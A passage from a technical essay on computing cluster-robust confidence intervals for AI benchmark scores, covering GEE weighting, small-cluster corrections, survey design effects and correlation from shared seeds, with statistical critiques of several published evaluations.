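The calculation assumed the same accuracy on short and long passages. Suppose instead that the model gets 90% right on the passages with 2 questions and 60% right on those with 20. An exchangeable working covariance gives a passage with $n_c$ questions the weight $n_c/[1+(n_c-1)\rho]$, the number of independent answers that its questions are worth. The estimate then depends on the working correlation:

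| Weighting | Weight of a long passage relative to a short one | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent working covariance | 10 | 62.7% |
| Exchangeable, correlation 0.1 | 3.8 | 66.3% |
| Exchangeable, correlation 0.5 | 1.4 | 72.4% |
| Every passage equal | 1 | 75.0% |

The model's accuracy is 62.7% on the average question and 75.0% on the average passage, and both are sensible targets. The 72.4% from exchangeable weights estimates neither, and more data would not move it towards either one. This problem does not show up in the sandwich variance, which measures only how much the estimate varies. Switching to exchangeable weights to reduce the half-width by two points would therefore have moved the score by nearly ten points.

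Differences in the fitted correlation also make models hard to compare. Two models could both score 90% on short passages and 60% on long ones, yet their reported scores would differ by six points if the fitted correlation were 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other.

Statisticians call this situation informative cluster size: the outcome depends on the size of the cluster even after accounting for the other variables in the model. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, give the example of a toxicology experiment on pregnant animals. Mothers who are especially susceptible to the toxin lose more foetuses and have more pups with birth defects, so small litters have higher defect rates. Standard GEE assumes that this doesn't happen. In medical trials that randomize whole clinics or schools, exchangeable GEE with informative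 sizes targets neither the average individual nor the average cluster, according to *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials*. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* attributes this to GEE not weighting participants equally.

It is less clear how often cluster size is informative in practice. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* notes that nobody had documented a case in such trials, but also that nobody had formally looked for one. It seems quite likely in reading tests, because a long, dense passage gives a question writer more material and is probably harder to read. An evaluator can check by comparing accuracy on passages with few questions to accuracy on passages with many, although a real difference may not show up in a small sample.

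A related problem arises in regressions. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much worse a model does on arithmetic questions, and these questions are concentrated in difficult passages. The model's chance of answering one question correctly is then related to the types of the other questions about the same passage. Seaman and colleagues report that Pepe and Anderson showed GEE is inconsistent in this case unless the working covariance treats the questions as independent. Even then, GEE estimates the overall gap between arithmetic and other questions, including the part caused by the passages.

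An independent working covariance with a sandwich variance clustered by passage seems safest for a headline score. If the target is the average passage, the evaluator can weight every passage equally. Either way, the evaluator's stated choice rather than an estimated correlation determines the target.

### Crowder's objection

Liang and Zeger's theorem allows the working correlation to be wrong, but it requires the estimated correlation to approach a fixed value as the number of clusters grows. In 1995 Martin Crowder objected that when the assumed correlation structure is wrong, there may be no well-defined value to approach, and then the theorem does not apply.

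If an analyst assumes the wrong correlation structure, the equation for estimating its parameter may have no solution. Suppose an evaluator asks each multiple-choice question three times, moving the correct option from A to B to C. A model that always picks the same letter gets exactly one of the three right, so the correlation between any two scores is −0.5. If it does this on 80% of the questions and guesses independently on the rest, the correlation is −0.4. Suppose the analyst wrongly assumes a correlation of $\alpha$ between neighbouring scores and $\alpha^2$ between the first and the last, and chooses $\alpha$ to match the average of the three correlations. Then $2\alpha+\alpha^2=-1.2$, or $(\alpha+1)^2=-0.2$, which has no real solution. If the true correlation were close to −1/3, the equation would have a solution in some samples and none in others.

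Crowder (2001), in *On repeated measures analysis with misspecified covariance structure*, still held that GEE had theoretical problems, although the older normal-likelihood approach gave biased estimates when the covariance was wrong. For benchmark averages, these problems are fairly easy to avoid. An independent working covariance has no correlation to estimate. An exchangeable correlation is usually estimated by averaging products of residuals, and this average normally has a limit even if the true correlations differ from pair to pair. In the multiple-choice example, the limit would be −0.4.

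Exchangeable fits sometimes fail for ordinary numerical reasons. In simulated trials with few clusters, *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* found that the software often didn't converge when cluster sizes varied a lot. On average, 20% of fits failed with a mean cluster size of 10 and 34% with a mean size of 50. With an independent working correlation, fewer than 3% failed in most scenarios.

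### One odds ratio for several different effects

Recent AI evaluations have used GEE mainly to compare conditions or models. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed language models to accept a false answer to a factual question that the models had first answered correctly, then saved the conversation and asked again with all, some or none of it included. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse protein design requests at three levels of biological risk.

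Dutta and colleagues and Weidener and colleagues summarized their main comparison with a single odds ratio, the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Weng and colleagues fitted a similar model with one effect of rewording for all judges. In all three studies the effect varies widely between subgroups. The subgroup values for the first two studies in this table are calculated from the reported counts and rates:

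| Study | Comparison | Single odds ratio | Odds ratios within subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Correct with full history vs fresh conversation | 0.055 | From 0 for Qwen 3.5 2B to 1 for Qwen 3.5 9B |
| Weidener and colleagues | Refusal by Anthropic's models vs others | 21 | 5 for benign requests, 68 for borderline ones, infinite for dual-use ones |
| Weng and colleagues | Flip after rewording vs after repetition | Not reported | From 2.4 for GPT-5.4-mini to 16 for Gemini 3 Flash |

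The problem here is in the model for the means, whereas the sandwich variance is designed to handle a wrong covariance. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their odds ratio does not describe a common effect. Llama 3.2 3B accounts for 35 of the net 46 extra correct answers in fresh conversations. Their test for differences between models was not significant ($p=0.14$), but with 16 parameters and a modest amount of data it had limited power, so the result is weak evidence that the models respond alike.

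The odds ratio of 0.055 also makes the effect look larger than many readers would expect from the counts. Models answered correctly in 68 of 126 cases (54%) with the full history and in 114 of 126 (90%) in a fresh conversation, which gives an odds ratio of 0.12. The reported ratio also adjusts for the model and the source of the question. Adjusting for strong predictors usually moves an odds ratio further from 1, even when the groups are perfectly balanced. Most readers would learn more from the two percentages than from either ratio.

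Dutta and colleagues clustered their 635 observations by question and assumed an exchangeable correlation. Clustering by question is sensible, because several models may have accepted the false answer to the same question. But each question contributes about five observations for every model that accepted its false answer, so cluster size depends on how the models behaved. A question has about five times as many observations if all five models accepted the false answer as it does if only one did. Every case appears under the same main conditions, so this can't unbalance the comparison, but the estimate may give more weight to questions where several models accepted the false answer.

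### What the safety-judge test compares

Weng and colleagues clustered by item, again with an exchangeable working correlation, and found strong evidence that rewording a policy changes verdicts ($\chi^2=101.86$). Clustering by item is right, since all the verdicts on one item concern the same agent's actions. They write that the test controls for the judge, but their equation has no judge term. The equation includes an interaction between rewording and ambiguity, so the tested coefficient is the effect of rewording on unambiguous items only, averaged over the judges.

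A more serious question is whether the reported odds ratio is consistent with the baseline. The judge GPT-5.4-mini disagreed with itself in 6.8% of pairs of identical runs, and meaning-preserving rewording added 1.1 points, which was not significant. Those rates imply an odds ratio of about 1.2, but Weng and colleagues report 2.38 ($p<0.0001$) from a separate test.

Halving the baseline comes close to reproducing the odds ratios for all four judges, probably because the test compared each of the three identical runs with their majority verdict. When the runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one of the three runs disagrees with the majority. The halved baseline is too low for noisy items, because each run helps to decide the majority. If a verdict is a coin toss, a run disagrees with its own group's majority a quarter of the time, while a new verdict would disagree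 half the time. On items whose verdicts rarely change, the halved baseline is about right and the pairwise one is too high. If the GEE test also used the halved baseline, its $\chi^2$ overstates the evidence for GPT-5.4-mini. The evidence for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash depends much less on the choice of baseline, because their verdicts hardly varied between identical runs.

### Is a correlation of 0.022 small?

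RefusalBench has 141 prompts, and the main regression uses 12,684 answers from 18 models that each saw every prompt five times. Weidener and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of about 0.022 for answers to the same prompt. They take this as confirmation that clustered standard errors are enough and a full model with random effects for prompts is unnecessary.

The conclusion may be right, but the small correlation doesn't support it. A sandwich variance is valid whether the correlation is large or small, and the choice between the two methods depends mostly on what the analyst wants to estimate. Clustering also still matters at a correlation of 0.022. Each prompt has about 90 answers, so the design effect for a pooled refusal rate is $1+89\times0.022\approx3$, and the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as the naive one. For benign requests, Weidener and colleagues give a pooled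 refusal rate of 20.0% with an interval of 18.8% to 21.2%, which treats 4,226 answers as independent. With a design effect of 3, the interval would be about 17.9% to 22.1%, even if the 18 models are treated as fixed.

Weidener and colleagues describe the 0.022 as the share of the total variance that is due to the prompt. But risk level is a property of the prompt, and differences between the three levels account for 3.7% of the variance, so 0.022 must be the share that remains after adjusting for risk level and perhaps for the type of task. They also report a variance between prompts of 0.405 on the log-odds scale. With the usual residual variance of $\pi^2/3$, this implies a correlation of 0.11. For answers coded as 0 or 1 with a refusal rate near 30%, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.08 and a design effect of about 8. The 0.022 could still be correct, because many of the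 models almost never refuse, whatever the prompt.

A correlation pooled over 18 models also can't be used for a single model's score. For any one answer, only four of the 89 others to the same prompt come from the same model, and those four are often nearly identical to it. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different results in only 6 of 703 matched trials. This would be very unlikely if either model's answers varied much between trials, so the correlation between Opus 4.5's repeated answers to a prompt must be above 0.9. The reported interval for its refusal rate on benign requests is 27.2% to 39.2%, or about 6 points on each side. For benign requests in general, the interval should be about 13 points on each side, because the model's 235 answers carry little more information than 47 independent ones.

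For the comparison between providers, models are more important clusters than prompts. Every model answered every prompt, so a prompt that makes all models more likely to refuse partly cancels out of the comparison. Variation between models doesn't cancel, because each model either belongs to Anthropic or doesn't. The interval for the odds ratio of 21 was 14.6 to 30.3 when clustering by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 when clustering by model. On the log scale, clustering by model gives a standard error about 3.6 times as large.

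Weidener and colleagues rightly prefer the wider interval for this comparison. It treats the models as a sample from a larger population, which is appropriate for claims about how a provider's models tend to behave, but not for claims about these 18 models alone. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because only four of the 18 models are Anthropic's and two of those behave almost identically.

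## How many clusters are enough?

A sandwich interval tends to be too narrow when there are only a few clusters, even if the evaluator has chosen the right ones. Residuals from the fitted accuracy are slightly too small, as with the Pearson function. The variance estimate is also noisy, because each cluster contributes only one squared total to it.

### Small residuals and a noisy estimate

Cluster $c$ has $n_c$ answers, of which $T_c$ are correct, and its share of all $n$ answers is $h_c=n_c/n$. Its residual total is $R_c=T_c-n_c\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average score over all answers. A cluster with an unusually high total also raises $\bar y$, so subtracting $n_c\bar y$ removes a fraction $h_c$ of the cluster's own deviation. With $G$ clusters of equal size, the sandwich variance is on average $(G-1)/G$ of the true variance, so with 5 clusters it is on average 20% too small.

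The factor $G/(G-1)$ mentioned earlier removes this bias but leaves the noise. If the cluster totals are normal, the estimated variance has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(G-1)}$, which is 23% for 40 clusters and 47% for 10. An interval that is too short by chance loses more coverage than an equally overlong one gains, so the average coverage falls below 95%. Student's t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier. For equal clusters with normal totals, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals works out as follows:

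| Clusters | Coverage with 1.96, uncorrected | Coverage with 1.96 and $G/(G-1)$ | Multiplier that gives 95% with $G/(G-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 2.02 |

In the passage example, the t multiplier widens the interval from 7.6 points on each side to 7.8, so the correction hardly matters with 40 equal passages. It matters much more for variation between runs, since evaluators often have only three or four runs.

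### Corrections for unequal clusters

A constant factor can't correct clusters of different sizes, because a large cluster's residuals shrink more than a small one's. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, compare three variance estimates. The most common, CV1, only multiplies the sandwich by a constant, which for a plain average is $G/(G-1)$. The other two rescale the residuals cluster by cluster. In the notation of the sandwich formula, with an independent working covariance, define the leverage matrix $H_c=D_cA^{-1}D_c^{\top}V_c^{-1}$. CR2 (also called CV2) replaces the residuals $r_c$ with $(I-H_c)^{-1/2}r_c$. Lloyd Mancl and Timothy DeRouen's correction for GEE uses the full inverse, $(I-H_c)^{-1}r_c$. For a plain average they become

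$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}_{\text{CR2}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\frac{R_c^2}{1-h_c},\qquad \widehat{\operatorname{Var}}_{\text{MD}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\frac{R_c^2}{(1-h_c)^2}.$$

CR2 is exactly unbiased if the answers are independent. The third estimate, CV3, is $(G-1)/G$ times the Mancl–DeRouen one, and an evaluator can compute it without any matrices. Leave out one cluster at a time, recalculate the score $\bar y_{(c)}$ each time, and take

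$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}_{\text{CV3}}=\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_c(\bar y_{(c)}-\bar y)^2.$$

This is the jackknife. With equal clusters, CV1, CR2 and CV3 all agree.

The CV1, CR2 and CV3 standard errors differ a lot when one cluster is much larger than the rest. Suppose one passage supplies half of a benchmark's questions and 20 others supply 2.5% each, and differences between passages dominate the variance, so every passage's average varies equally. Judging by the expected value of each variance estimate, the CV1 standard error is 57% of the true one, the CR2 standard error is 75%, and the CV3 standard error is about right.

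Even an unbiased variance is then extremely noisy, because it depends almost entirely on one passage. The Satterthwaite approximation measures this by choosing the degrees of freedom that match the noise in the variance estimate:

$$d=\frac{2\,[\operatorname{E}(\widehat{\operatorname{Var}})]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\operatorname{Var}})}.$$

For equal clusters with normal totals, $d$ is $G-1$. In the lopsided benchmark, $G-1$ is 20, but $d$ for CR2 is 3.6 if one treats the answers as independent and 1.2 if passage differences dominate. The corresponding multipliers are 2.9 and roughly 9. So the analyst again needs a working model of the correlations, this time to decide how far to trust the variance estimate. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) recommends routinely using CR2 with estimated degrees of freedom, and finds in its examples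 that the degrees of freedom matter more than the change to the variance.

The wild cluster bootstrap calculates p-values by simulation instead of from the t distribution. To test a candidate accuracy $\mu_0$, the analyst subtracts $\mu_0$ from every score to get residuals. In each of at least 9,999 rounds, the analyst randomly decides for each cluster whether to flip the signs of all its residuals, then recalculates the t statistic. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the t statistic is larger in absolute value than the one from the real data. The 95% interval contains every $\mu_0$ with a p-value of at least 5%.

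With five clusters, there are only 32 possible patterns of signs, and two of them give the observed t statistic or its negative. If the analyst counts these ties, the p-value can't fall below 6.25%, so the 95% interval includes every value. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a version with six possible multipliers instead of two signs, which largely solves this problem.

Reversing signs also treats high and low deviations as equally likely, which poorly describes passages on a benchmark where the model scores 97%. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the only known analysis for small numbers of clusters requires the clusters to be rather similar.

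### Why no single threshold is safe

Didenko and colleagues cite a standard minimum of about 50 clusters, and expect nominal 5% tests to have a false positive rate of 8–12% with 11–20 clusters. For equal clusters with normally distributed totals, the uncorrected formula gives a rate of 7–9% with that many clusters, and applying the $G/(G-1)$ factor and a t multiplier brings the rate back to 5%. The minimum therefore depends partly on which formula the evaluator uses.

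The number of clusters needed depends even more on how evenly the data are divided among them. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any "magic number". They write that CV1 with a t multiplier can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, and unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. In simulations they cite where one cluster held half the data, nominal 5% tests with 201 clusters rejected a true hypothesis almost half the time.

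A plain average shows how this can happen. If the deviations of the other 200 clusters nearly cancel, the score is off by about half of the large cluster's deviation. But the large cluster also pulls the average halfway towards itself, which halves its residual, so the estimated standard error is only about a quarter of that deviation. The true value then lies about two standard errors from the score in almost every sample, at the edge of a 95% interval, so the interval contains it only about half the time.

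*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested a similar case with 50 clusters, sized in proportion to company incorporations in US states, so Delaware had about 53% of the observations. Tests with all three variance estimates rejected too often, but CV3 did much better than the other two, and new bootstrap methods that use the jackknife worked very well. However, CV3 can be too cautious. MacKinnon and colleagues have seen it reject too rarely in some simulations, which they have never seen with CV1 or CR2.

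Very small clusters do little harm. By MacKinnon and colleagues' reasoning, 25 clusters of about 200 observations plus 15 tiny ones behave like 25 clusters, and 5 large ones plus 15 tiny ones behave like 5. A rough count that reflects this is $1/\sum_c h_c^2$, assuming every cluster's average has the same variance. It gives 3.8 for the lopsided benchmark above, and 24 instead of 40 for the earlier benchmark with 20 passages of 2 questions and 20 passages of 20.

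*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the usual wild cluster bootstrap fails, even with unlimited clusters, when the cluster totals have a finite mean but infinite variance. A benchmark that takes most of its questions from a few huge documents may behave similarly, although no finite benchmark has cluster totals with infinite variance.

Comparisons between groups of clusters need enough clusters in each group. RefusalBench compares 4 Anthropic models with 14 others. Suppose the models in both groups vary equally on the log-odds scale. The four Anthropic residuals must sum to zero, so that group's contribution to the estimated variance is a quarter too small, and the Satterthwaite degrees of freedom are about 5 instead of 17. If the reported odds-ratio interval of 5.7 to 77.6 corrects for neither problem, using CR2 with a t multiplier would widen it to roughly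 3 to 150. Anthropic's models would still refuse more often, but the size of the difference would be very uncertain.

Lin advises researchers with few clusters to use bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses. For a benchmark score, CV3 with a t multiplier seems the best default, because leaving out each passage in turn also shows whether one of them dominates. But the accuracy of corrected tests still depends on the number of clusters and the study design, according to *Guidance for Addressing Individual Time Effects* (2026), a simulation study of medical trials.

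### Testing the case for a Bayesian interval

Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop using intervals like "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), they drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 benchmarks for each accuracy.

The paper's first experiment used independent questions, and its nominal 95% intervals had the 92.5% coverage at 100 questions mentioned earlier. Much of that shortfall comes from benchmarks with all answers right or all wrong, where the interval has zero width and must miss the true accuracy. When the true accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, every number of correct answers from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so this happens in 2 of 101 benchmarks. These benchmarks account for 2.0 of the 7.5 points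 of missed coverage, and coverage for the rest is about 94.4%. At 10 questions, 18% of benchmarks give zero-width intervals. The Wilson interval, which uses the variance at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed score, performed well at every size, as did a simple Bayesian interval.

The second experiment grouped the questions into clusters. Each benchmark had an overall accuracy $\theta$, again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a number $d$ that controlled how similar accuracy was across clusters. The accuracy on each cluster was drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $d\theta$ and $d(1-\theta)$. Only a Bayesian interval from a beta-binomial model reached nominal coverage at every benchmark size. The standard clustered interval fell short on small benchmarks.

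However, the Bayesian interval used the same model that generated the data, with the same prior distributions for $\theta$ and $d$. Then 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size, apart from numerical error. The result confirms that the code works but gives little information about how the interval would perform on real benchmarks.

The simulated correlations were also strong. The intraclass correlation in this model is $1/(1+d)$, and Bowyer and colleagues drew $d$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average correlation is therefore 0.60, and fewer than 2% of the simulated benchmarks have a correlation below 0.2. Rough estimates of the correlations for Miller's three benchmarks were 0.1 to 0.5.

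Bowyer and colleagues partly address the first objection in an appendix. They generated data with true accuracies concentrated near 50%, 83% or 17%, or fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, while keeping the Bayesian interval's uniform prior, and its coverage stayed close to nominal. But $d$ always came from the distribution that the interval assumed. On a benchmark with few clusters and a true correlation of 0.1, the prior on $d$ would pull the estimated correlation upwards, and the interval would probably be too wide.

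The clustered interval in the comparison also had neither the $G/(G-1)$ factor nor a t multiplier. Bowyer and colleagues did try t intervals when comparing two models on independent questions. Coverage improved, but they dismissed the intervals as useless because the smallest samples gave widths of more than 100 points. That is fair for a test of 3 questions, but with 10 to 20 clusters, the t multiplier makes an interval only 7–15% wider.

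Their broader warning still holds, since the uncorrected clustered interval covers the true value too rarely when there are few clusters. But the experiment doesn't show that an evaluator needs a full Bayesian model to fix this.

### Effective sample sizes from survey statistics

Survey statisticians have had several frequentist methods for clustered data of this kind since the 1990s, although Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of none that is readily available. Survey statisticians divide the number of answers by the design effect to get an effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, and put it into an interval designed for independent answers. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* does this for the Wilson interval. The result is the quasi-score interval described earlier, with $\phi$ equal to the design effect. In the passage example,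 that interval ran from 62.0% to 77.0%. J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott's adjustment, which divides a chi-square statistic by the design effect, gives the same interval for a single proportion.

Edward Korn and Barry Graubard put the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. They also reduce it to allow for the noise in the estimated design effect:

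$$n_{\text{eff}}^{*}=\frac{n}{\text{design effect}}\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{t_{d}}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of clusters minus the number of strata and each $t$ is the 95% multiplier for that many degrees of freedom. The next table compares the passage example with a smaller benchmark of 10 passages and 200 answers, on which the model scores 95%. Both have a design effect of 5.7.

| Method | 40 passages, score 70% | 10 passages, score 95% |
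|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors | 62–78% | 88–102% |
| t multiplier | 62–78% | 87–103% |
| Wilson with $n_{\text{eff}}$ | 62–77% | 82–99% |
| Wilson with $n_{\text{eff}}^{*}$ | 62–77% | 80–99% |
| Korn–Graubard | 61–78% | 79–100% |

The choice barely matters in the first case. In the second, the t multiplier extends the interval further above 100%, while the survey methods extend it downwards, where the uncertainty is.

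These methods are easy to obtain. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* offers five such intervals, including Wilson and Clopper–Pearson. In R, the `survey` package's function *svyciprop* has both, and the Korn–Graubard interval takes three lines:

```r
library(survey)
des <- svydesign(ids = ~passage, weights = ~1, data = d)
svyciprop(~I(score == 1), des, method = "beta")
```

Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, tested how well such intervals cover by simulating 648 combinations of sample size, cluster size, correlation and other features, with 10,000 samples each. Samples had 30 to 280 observations in clusters of up to 7, and the intraclass correlation was at most 0.25. The expected proportions were 5%, 10% and 30%, which by symmetry correspond to accuracies of 95%, 90% and 70%.

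When Franco and colleagues used the true design effect, intervals other than the usual 1.96 type seldom had seriously low coverage. When they estimated the design effect directly from the spread of the cluster totals, every type of interval had low coverage in some settings, especially with few expected successes. The Clopper–Pearson interval tended to cover too often, but it was very wide. Most of the difficulty thus comes from estimating the design effect, and a better interval formula can't remove it.

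Their most effective remedy was to assume a single correlation for all clusters, estimate it from the pooled data, and calculate the design effect from $1+(m-1)\rho$. This improved coverage more than the degrees-of-freedom adjustments did. They recommend combining it with the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

This is evidence in favour of the working covariance. The sandwich variance avoids assuming a common correlation, but with few clusters the noise this adds can distort the error bars more than a slightly wrong assumption would. However, Franco and colleagues generated every population with a common correlation, so their simulations favoured the method that assumes one, much as Bowyer and colleagues' simulations favoured the Bayesian interval. An evaluator with 15 passages of similar length could reasonably use the pooled correlation. With passages of very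 different kinds, it would be sensible to calculate both intervals and report the wider one.

### When every answer is correct

If all 800 answers are correct, every residual is zero and so is the sandwich variance. The $G/(G-1)$ factor, CR2, CV3 and a t multiplier don't help, because they only rescale zeros. The estimated design effect is undefined, so the survey methods can't compute an effective sample size. Franco and colleagues set aside samples with an estimated variance of zero, so their coverage figures don't apply to this case.

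The evaluator needs a correlation from somewhere else, such as a weaker model's answers to the same benchmark. The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for a perfect score is $n_{\text{eff}}/(n_{\text{eff}}+1.96^2)$, and it varies considerably with the assumed correlation:

| Assumption | Effective sample size | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All answers independent | 800 | 99.5% |
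| Correlations of the passage example | 140 | 97.3% |
| Answers about one passage always agree | 40 | 91.2% |

The 800 correct answers can't show which row is right. A correlation estimated from a model that scores 70% may be wrong for one that scores nearly 100%.

Scores just below 100% have a milder form of the problem. A model that makes 8 mistakes in 800 answers scores 99%. The clustered standard error is 0.3 points if the mistakes fall on eight different passages and 1.0 point if they all fall on one. In the second case, if the sample had happened to miss that passage, the score would have been 100% and the standard error zero.

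A perfect score gives a lower bound on accuracy that holds however strongly the answers within a passage are correlated. A passage counts as a success only if the model answers every question about it correctly. The exact binomial interval for 40 successes out of 40 passages starts at 91.2%, assuming only that the passages are independent draws from the population. When all passages have the same number of questions, the model's accuracy is at least as high as its share of perfect passages, so 91.2% is a valid lower bound for accuracy too. The bound weakens quickly once there are mistakes. With eight mistakes on eight different passages, it falls to 64%, even though the model still scores 99%.

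## What if all items in a run share a seed or a prompt?

Corrections for few clusters still assume that answers about different passages are independent. An evaluator can break that assumption by using one random seed for a whole run or putting the same worked examples before every question. Confusing examples, for instance, would make the model's answers slightly worse on all 40 passages.

Statisticians call items and runs crossed when every item appears in every run. If answers in the same run are correlated, no grouping divides the table into independent clusters. An answer about passage 1 shares its run with answers about passage 2, and those share their passage with answers from the other runs, so these links connect all 800 answers. Treating the whole table as one cluster doesn't work either, because the residuals from the overall average sum to zero, so the sandwich variance would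 be zero.

### How a correlation of 0.01 widens the interval

Suppose the run accounts for 0.01 of the variance of an answer in the passage example, so that the remainder falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Any two answers in the same run then have an extra correlation of 0.01. Each answer shares its run with answers to 199 other questions, so the design effect rises from 5.7 to

$$1+3(0.50)+16(0.20)+199(0.01)=7.69,$$

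and the half-width of the interval rises from 7.6 points to 8.8. The variance of the score is now

$$\frac{0.042}{40}+\frac{0.063}{200}+\frac{0.0021}{4}+\frac{0.1029}{800}.$$

Only more runs can shrink the third term. It is larger than the question term, even though questions contribute thirty times as much as runs to the variance of a single answer.

Even a share of 0.01 means that the model's expected score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0021}$, or 4.6 points. If the claim is only about these 200 questions, the passage and question terms drop out but the run term stays, raising the half-width from 2.2 points to 5.0.

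Clustering by passage can't detect the problem, because a good or bad run shifts all the passages equally and subtracting the overall average removes the shift. The formula still gives 7.6 points. Clustering by run gives about 5.0 points because it leaves out the differences between passages.

### Do answers in the same run move together?

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for this kind of correlation in small open language models. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so if every answer has its own sampling seed (the number that starts the random generator used to pick output tokens), nothing should make the model get two questions right in the same runs and wrong in the others. Ali ran twelve such experiments of 30 to 100 runs each, with questions from MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school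 maths). Ali analysed only the questions that a model got right in 5–95% of its runs.

With 100 runs, a single correlation between two questions has a typical error of about 0.1, which would hide most real effects. Ali therefore pooled the correlations by computing the largest eigenvalue of their matrix. If $n$ questions all have correlation $\kappa$ with one another, the largest eigenvalue of the true matrix is $1+(n-1)\kappa$, the same formula as the design effect. With $R$ runs, noise alone pushes the measured value up to about $(1+\sqrt{n/R})^2$. These are some of the results for MMLU, with 100 runs each:

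| Model and setting | Questions analysed | Limit for noise | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, a seed for each answer | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a seed for each answer | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a seed for each run | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a set of examples for each run | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, a set of examples for each run | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 |

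None of the twelve experiments with separate seeds exceeded the limit, and all three experiments with a shared seed or shared examples did.

The test could have missed some correlation in the first group. In simulations, it always detected a correlation of about 0.025 among all of Llama's 173 questions, but it detected the same correlation among Qwen's 43 questions only 47% of the time. When only nine questions were correlated, with a correlation of about 0.1, the test detected it in at most a quarter of the simulations.

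The number of correct answers in each run is a more direct check for an error bar, because the benchmark score is based on that total. With separate seeds, the variance of this count was 0.61 to 1.09 times what independent answers would give. A run share of 0.01, as in the passage example, would make that ratio about 5. Ali's results are good evidence that separately seeded answers are close to independent once the questions are fixed, at least for models of this size.

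### Why a shared seed can leave the total unchanged

The software in Ali's experiments picks a token by drawing a random number for each possible token from an exponential distribution. It divides each token's probability by its number and outputs the token with the largest result. Suppose a model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the random numbers are 1.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.0. The results are 0.50, 2.00, 0.17 and 0.03, so the model answers B.

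With a shared seed, every question in the run gets the same small number for B at that step. Each answer, taken alone, still follows the model's probabilities. But the run has too many B's, so it gains on questions whose correct answer is B and loses on the others. In Qwen's shared-seed experiment, the proportions of the four letters varied 11.8 times as much between runs as expected by chance.

Gains and losses largely cancelled in the total. The variance of the number of correct answers was 0.83 times the value for independent answers. This doesn't show that sharing a seed makes scores more stable, because with only 100 runs the uncertainty range for the ratio is roughly 0.64 to 1.12, which includes 1.

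The cancellation isn't guaranteed on other benchmarks. Suppose half the correct answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes" and the model has a 70% chance of getting each question right. With a shared seed, the model gets every question right in 40% of runs, and only the "yes" questions or only the "no" questions right in the other 60%. The average is still 70%, but every run scores either 100% or 50%. On this kind of test, gains and losses cancel exactly if the chances of a correct answer are spread symmetrically around 50%, which may be roughly true of the uncertain questions that Ali analysed.

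The link probably weakens when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the answer letter then comes at a different step for each question. Ali's shared-seed experiment didn't test this, because its only model answered directly with a letter.

### Shared examples and shared wording

Few-shot prompts put several solved questions before the one the model must answer. In two of Ali's experiments, each run drew five examples at random and used them for all its questions. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters, and the variance of its number of correct answers was 1.51 times the value for independent answers ($p=0.001$). Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy the letters, but its runs agreed more on the uncertain questions when they shared an example.

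Applying Llama's ratio to the passage example puts the invented run share in proportion:

| Correlation within runs | Half-width for these 200 questions | Half-width for the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| Variance ratio of 1.51, as for Llama-3-8B | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Run share of 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

An effect of the size Ali measured hardly matters when a benchmark has 40 passages and the claim is about the population. It matters more for claims about fixed questions, and for very large benchmarks, where the other sources of noise have nearly averaged out.

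*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* measured several such sources at once. For a design with $N$ items, $V$ prompt wordings and $R$ repeated answers, a simplified form of its formula is

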